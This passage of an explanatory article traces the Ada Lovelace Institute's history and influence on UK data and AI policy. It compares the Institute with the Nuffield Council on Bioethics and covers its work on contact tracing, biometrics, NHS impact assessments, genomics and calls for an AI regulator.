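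Michelle Brook and Anthony Zacharzewski of the Democratic Society, a group that promotes public participation, doubted that a panel of experts could earn trust. Their paper for the October seminar argued that adding a few lay members would not solve the problem, because lay members can become expert enough to adopt one side's arguments. They wanted any new body to hear directly from a wide range of citizens. They thought citizens' juries could help with major questions but were too expensive for everyday use, so they also suggested online panels. Simon Burall of Involve, another participation charity, warned against leaving this work to a central body, because the organisations that used data needed to understand the public's views themselves. Gardam admitted that the Foundation had not yet worked out how the Convention should involve the public.

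### Anticipating problems

Colette Bowe, a trustee of the Foundation, said at the launch that the public usually scrutinised data and automated technology only after something had gone wrong. She cited two stories in the news that month, the first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car and the allegations that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook data. The Institute's task was to have "these conversations before a critical incident". The Council's founders had expressed much the same hope about medicine.

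Gardam himself raised the main objection. New medical techniques mostly come from universities and companies that work under institutional scrutiny. They take a long time to reach the public, and few people have the power to put them into practice. Digital technology has "innumerably more actors", and an idea can be in public use almost at once. Mitochondrial donation needed Parliament's approval, which gave the Council time to report, but a company can change how it ranks job applicants or news stories without such permission. A working party that studies the change for 18 months may end up reporting on a product the company has already replaced.

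The objection is strongest against inquiries into particular products, but many of the underlying questions last much longer. In evidence to the Commons committee's 2016 inquiry, the Council argued that consent given when an organisation collects data cannot fully protect people, because no one can foresee all the ways others may link or re-use it. That point applied to hospital records and would apply to many later uses of AI. Gardam also wanted the Convention to judge technology already in use "in the light of what is likely to follow", which requires less foresight than predicting inventions.

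But an advisory body cannot make anyone act on its warnings, even when they are correct. The Council had warned in 2015 that health data projects could lose public confidence if they ignored people's preferences and values. In its reply to techUK, it cited DeepMind's work with patient data from the Royal Free hospital in London as a clear example.

### Advice without powers

Gardam thought that the Council's influence rested partly on its lack of formal powers. He also pointed to its "shared realm of interest" with the HFEA and the Human Tissue Authority. That relationship had helped with mitochondrial donation, but it is harder to reproduce. The ICO was the closest equivalent to the HFEA for data, but it was mainly responsible for personal data, and most data protection rules no longer applied once an organisation had anonymised its data. Leyser's letter listed several other regulators with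 some responsibility for data, covering competition, energy, communications and finance, but none oversaw AI as a whole.

Shah's plan to pair the Convention with a stronger ICO would have helped, but the government instead created the CDEI, another advisory body. Gardam's remit for the Convention made the difficulty worse, because a regulator often has no grounds to stop a lawful use of data or attach conditions to it. The Convention would therefore have spent much of its time on the kind of problem on which the Council has made slow progress, such as embryo models.

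The planners also hoped to influence companies directly. Imogen Parker, who led the Institute's development at the Foundation, wanted it to build up practical ethical "case law", and Gardam suggested fellowships to train data ethicists who could work in technology companies. Companies might well find worked examples more useful than general advice. But a company could ignore the Institute's conclusions whenever following them became expensive, because they would not bind it the way binding precedents bind lower courts.

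### Medicine's advantages

The remaining limit Gardam mentioned was that ethics had "always been a formal part of the architecture of medical culture". Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford specialist in data ethics, developed a similar point much more fully in a 2019 article, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. By then, at least 84 public-private initiatives had published principles or other high-level guidance for AI, and many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics. He argued that such principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

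Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and have a fiduciary duty to put those patients' interests first. AI developers usually work for organisations whose interests may conflict with those of users. Medicine's long professional history has also given doctors common standards of good conduct, while developers come from many backgrounds. Hospitals have tested ways of applying principles to decisions about particular patients, such as ethics committees and clinical guidelines. Doctors who break the rules can lose their licence to practise, but software developers generally don't need a licence.

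Some of medicine's advantages are fairly recent, since fertility treatment had no statutory regulator until after the 1990 Act. So the lack of similar arrangements for AI in 2019 did not mean that nobody could build them. Elizabeth Seger defended the principles themselves in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She accepted that they are a poor starting point for writing detailed rules, but thought they could gradually change the culture of AI development, including what developers see as their responsibility. That is plausible, but gradual change offers little protection in the meantime from a company that adopts principles for publicity.

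Mittelstadt was criticising lists of principles, whereas an advisory council takes a particular question, hears evidence and recommends action to a named body. His point about turning principles into practice is therefore less damaging to a council, since this is much of what a working party does. A council can also sometimes help people with different aims find a position they can all accept. The lack of professional norms and accountability is a more serious problem. A royal college and a regulator could act on the Council's report on prenatal testing. Shah suggested that the Convention write a code of conduct with bodies such as the Royal Statistical Society, but data scientists can work without joining any of them.

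The Foundation also commissioned a research roadmap to help plan the Institute's work. Jess Whittlestone and colleagues at Cambridge published it in 2019. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where several of them worked, they found no agreed ethical framework for AI and little shared understanding of the main issues. Even a familiar term like "bias" could mean one thing in a technical application and another in court. They recommended concentrating on cases where values conflict, such as when using personal data would make a public service more efficient but reduce privacy. They argued that researchers would need to clarify the terms, find out what the technology could do and learn what different groups thought of it to deal with such conflicts. This programme was better suited to an institute with its own researchers than to a panel meeting a few times a year.

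## What the Ada Lovelace Institute has done since 2018

The Institute became a research organisation overseen by a board, broadly as its 2018 prospectus had outlined. Gaia Marcus has directed it since 2024. Julie Maxton, who sat on the first board when she was at the Royal Society, now chairs the Oversight Board. The Institute's recruitment page, *Oversight Board*, describes the members as "critical friends" of the staff. They meet four or five times a year, oversee strategy and performance, suggest research questions, and comment on individual projects when staff ask. They do not adopt reports, which is the central job of the Council's members.

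The Institute is larger than the Council, with an average of 26 staff in 2025 compared with the Council's 16. According to the Nuffield Foundation's accounts, the Institute spent £2.87 million that year, down from £3.23 million in 2024, although the text of the same annual report says that spending rose. Money from outside the Foundation paid for half of the Institute's work in 2024 and about a quarter in 2025. The Institute relies mainly on the Foundation, which has committed funding until 2029, while the Council has three equal funders.

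Companies cannot fund the Ada Lovelace Institute. Its *How we work with industry* also rules out private consultancy and non-disclosure agreements, though companies can propose research, join workshops and give interviews, sometimes anonymously. The other funders listed in its *Our funders* are the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Health Foundation and Luminate. The first is a state agency, and Luminate's money comes from the founder of eBay.

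The Institute's board includes people from industry. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Centre for Technomoral Futures Director is new Ada Lovelace Institute Oversight Board* names Shakir Mohamed, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture among its appointees. In 2017 the Council argued that an ethics unit inside DeepMind could not be independent enough to win public confidence. Having one DeepMind employee on an outside board is a much smaller problem, and Mohamed brings technical knowledge that the Institute needs, but the Institute also studies his employer's products.

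### Apps and passes in the pandemic

The Institute faced its first large test in spring 2020, when ministers were planning a contact-tracing app. That April it published a rapid review, *Exit through the App Store?*. Staff examined the published research and consulted specialists in technology, public health and law. They found too little evidence to justify an immediate national launch, and recommended a new Act to limit who could use the data, for what purpose and for how long.

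Ministers could have acted on both points. They tried their app on the Isle of Wight in May, abandoned its design in June after it failed to detect most iPhones, and launched a different app in September. The delay was consistent with the Institute's advice, but the failed trial explains it better. Ministers declined to legislate, even though Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had published a draft bill. Apple and Google probably had more influence over the app than any adviser, because they controlled how it could use Bluetooth on their phones.

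Early in 2021 the Institute borrowed more directly from the Council by convening an expert group on vaccine passports under Jonathan Montgomery, the Council's former chair. The group took weeks, whereas a working party would have taken 18 months. It concluded that a scheme was not yet justified, because a person's vaccination status was too weak a guide to their risk of infecting others. That December the government nevertheless required people in England to show a pass, obtained through vaccination or a negative test, at nightclubs and large events. It dropped the rule about six weeks later.

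The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2021* (2021) lists becoming a trusted voice on pandemic technology among the institute's early achievements. It also concludes that intervening while a policy is being formed is more effective than trying to change it afterwards. That is sensible, although the institute gave its pandemic advice early and ministers still rejected much of it.

### Facial recognition

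The Institute studied biometrics, technologies that identify or classify people by their bodies or behaviour, through public deliberation and legal research. In 2020 it assembled 50 members of the public as a Citizens' Biometrics Council. They heard from police, developers, campaigners and academics, and made 30 recommendations. They wanted stronger laws, an independent body to oversee the technology, and minimum standards that a system must meet before anyone uses it. They did not ask for a general ban.

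The Institute also commissioned Matthew Ryder, a barrister, to independently review the law on biometric data. In his 2022 report, he called for new legislation covering public and private uses of the data. He also called for police to suspend live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, until a binding code of practice was in place. The Court of Appeal had ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion.

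Only Parliament could pass the law that Ryder wanted, but the Home Office and the police could have paused live facial recognition in the meantime. Neither happened, and police forces used the technology more widely. In 2025 the Institute again reported that the rules were too fragmented to protect the public or give the police legal certainty. The Nuffield Foundation records that a Home Office consultation on police use of biometrics cited this report. The consultation counts as a result because it put the question of a legal framework back on the government's agenda, but it came more than three years after Ryder's review.

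### Medical images and a condition of access

The Institute has had its best chance of direct influence when a public body controlled something that companies wanted. The NHS AI Lab, which promoted the use of AI in the health service, was planning a national collection of medical images that developers could use to train and test their systems. The Lab asked the Institute to design an algorithmic impact assessment, a procedure for identifying the possible harms of a system before anyone builds or uses it.

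Under the design, published in 2022, a team applying for the images would write down what its system was for, whom it might harm and how. The team would then discuss these answers with patients and members of the public in a workshop, and revise them. A committee would read the revised assessment when deciding whether to grant access to the data. The NHS would publish the assessment, and the team would update it as the system changed.

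This gave the advice some force, because a developer that ignored the process could lose access to the images. The conditions that the HFEA attached to mitochondrial donation had similar force. The NHS agreed to try the procedure, which shows that officials valued it but not that an assessment changed a product. The method also offers no protection when a company already has all the data it needs.

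### Public opinion and public services

The Institute and the Alan Turing Institute have surveyed attitudes to AI twice. For the second, published in March 2025, they questioned 3,513 people across the UK. Of these, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

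Supporting regulation is easy when a question mentions no drawbacks. The Institute's later polling partly addressed this by asking about priorities, and the Nuffield Foundation reports overwhelming support for putting safety and positive social effects ahead of economic gains and the speed of innovation. Ministers had the power to respond with a bill. In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but more than two years later there was still no general AI law.

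Much of the Institute's recent work concerns how the state buys and uses AI. In 2025 it published two briefings that drew on six years of research and more than 30 of its reports on AI and data in public services. In them it argued for transparency, evaluation, a role for the public in design, and closer scrutiny of private suppliers. The Institute and the Foundation also reviewed AI in schools and found that its use was growing but few people were evaluating it. Officials invited the Institute to present to the first meeting of the prime minister's AI Exemplars programme, and it took its findings to two parliamentary committees, which shows that it gets a hearing in government. The Foundation makes the stronger claim that the Institute's research on procurement contributed to changes in how central and local government work together, but does not document this in detail.

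The clearest legislative result of 2025 was small. The Institute helped draft an amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill because it feared that large technology companies would describe commercial work as "scientific research" to benefit from looser data protection rules. According to the Foundation, this led to a statement in Parliament of what the term was meant to cover and a promise of early guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office. The Institute had identified a specific gap while the bill was still before Parliament, and a regulator with authority over data could address it.

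A legal analysis of advanced AI assistants, done with the law firm and consultancy AWO, found a much larger gap, concluding that existing law did not cover harms from assistants that people increasingly use for matters such as money and mental health. No single regulator could close that gap with guidance.

### Borrowing from the life sciences

The Institute and the Council ran a joint project on AI and genomics, which examined how machine learning might combine the small effects of many genetic variants to predict someone's future health. The project included a public deliberation and research on the science and the law. Its final report, *Predicting: The future of health?* (2024), advised caution about using such predictions widely in the NHS and warned of the risk of genetic discrimination. Britain limits insurers' use of predictive genetic tests mainly through a voluntary code agreed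 between the government and the industry.

Ministers and the NHS were responsible for the decision. In July 2025 the government's ten-year health plan committed the NHS to population-wide polygenic risk scoring, a closely related form of prediction. The project may yet affect the safeguards, but it did not persuade the government to hold back. The Council has since worked with the Foundation on similar scores in education, which might be said to predict how well a child will do at school. In November 2025 the Council, the Institute and the Foundation brought together the HFEA, the medicines regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, Apple and others to discuss governing new technologies.

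The Institute also studied a regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as a possible template for overseeing foundation models in *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. Foundation models are large general-purpose systems on which other companies build products. Before a company can sell a new drug or high-risk medical device in the United States, it must give the FDA evidence that the product is safe and effective. The agency can refuse approval, inspect the company, and demand more evidence after the product goes on sale.

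Stein and Dunlop proposed similar checkpoints during the development and release of the most capable models, with regulators and independent auditors able to examine the models. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because a drug is approved for a particular condition and a trial can measure whether it works, while a foundation model has thousands of possible uses and no single outcome to test. A regulator could still test for specific dangers and require access to the model.

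The European Union had the power to create such a system but created only part of it. Its 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but lets them release models without a regulator's approval. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute*, Dunlop doubted that a voluntary code written by industry would hold companies to account.

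### Parliament's case for a regulator

Britain has gone less far than the EU in regulating AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, describes the law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators responsible for some harms and no body to co-ordinate them. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI. The regulators told the committee in February that new powers would not be enough without more money and closer co-operation.

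The committee of MPs and peers called for a new regulator and an AI bill that would ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to risk. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports 20 recommendations, including a ban on using AI to infer emotions and a duty on developers to look for and address risks. The committee was particularly concerned that powerful developers could pass legal liability to the organisations using their systems, though these organisations often know less about the risks.

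Michael Birtwistle, the Institute's associate director for law and policy, gave evidence to the inquiry, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025). Computer Weekly reported his view that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well", with no regulator in several important areas, such as recruitment and employment. The committee reached much the same conclusion. It also held that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it, which is very close to the principle behind the governance work in the Institute's *Strategy 2025-28* (2025).

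That similarity is weak evidence of influence, because the committee held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions, so it would have heard the same point from others. Its specialist adviser was Karen Yeung, the legal scholar who had chaired the Council's working party on heritable genome editing. The committee has no power to legislate either. It can require the government to reply, normally within two months, but ministers decide what to do. A new prime minister had taken office in July and given the AI minister a place at Cabinet, which the committee welcomed as an opportunity.

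### Two advisory bodies created by governments

The CDEI, the government's own advisory body, began work at almost the same time as the Institute, and Computer Weekly noted that both announced their boards in late 2018. The CDEI published a review of bias in algorithms in 2020 and helped develop a standard format for public bodies to disclose their use of algorithms. In 2024 ministers made this format compulsory for central government departments, a rule that an outside body like the Institute could only recommend.

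The CDEI's position inside government also made it easy to dissolve. Ministers had intended to establish it in law but never did. Its independent advisory board ended in 2023, and in February 2024 the remaining staff became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in the science department. The Institute, which is funded from an endowment, has outlasted the CDEI as an independent source of advice.

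France extended its bioethics committee more directly. In 2019 the prime minister asked the national ethics committee to set up a pilot committee on digital technology, with members from computer science, law, philosophy and industry. The pilot committee issued opinions on chatbots, driverless cars and generative AI, and worked with the national ethics committee on the use of AI in medical diagnosis. A decree in May 2024 created a permanent digital ethics committee. The French committee is much closer than the Institute to the Convention that Gardam had described, but it also only advises, and its official status gives it no power over companies.

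### Access and leverage

The UK government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests some of the most capable models before their release, under voluntary arrangements with the companies that develop them. Ministers value the technical knowledge this brings. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

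The Ada Lovelace Institute has no comparable access. It can study products on the market, analyse contracts and laws, and interview people in companies. A company is unlikely to show an unreleased model to outsiders who refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement, so the Institute's rule against such agreements probably prevents it from studying these models. The rule also leaves it free to publish whatever it finds. The Institute is therefore better placed to study how an AI system affects a school or a hospital than to discover a dangerous capability before a company releases the system.

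Ben Wagner, a specialist in technology policy, argued in 2018 that companies and governments can use talk of ethics to escape regulation. An independent institute is less open to that charge than a company's own ethics board, but a company can still attend its workshops, praise its reports and carry on as before. The Institute's most concrete results came from public bodies that controlled data, public money or the wording of guidance. There is much less evidence that its advice has changed what large AI developers build.

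In response, the Institute largely agrees about the problem and asks for binding law. Dunlop said in his interview that companies will put commercial interests ahead of safety at critical moments unless something obliges them not to. In its 2025 strategy, the Institute claims to be only one of many organisations shaping events. It looks for effects in five areas: law and policy, professional practice, public understanding, attitudes, and the capacity of institutions to respond. This is a realistic account of how research influences policy, but it makes failure hard to identify, since a report that changes no law may still count as raising awareness. Most accounts of the Institute's influence come from the Institute itself or the Foundation that funds it.
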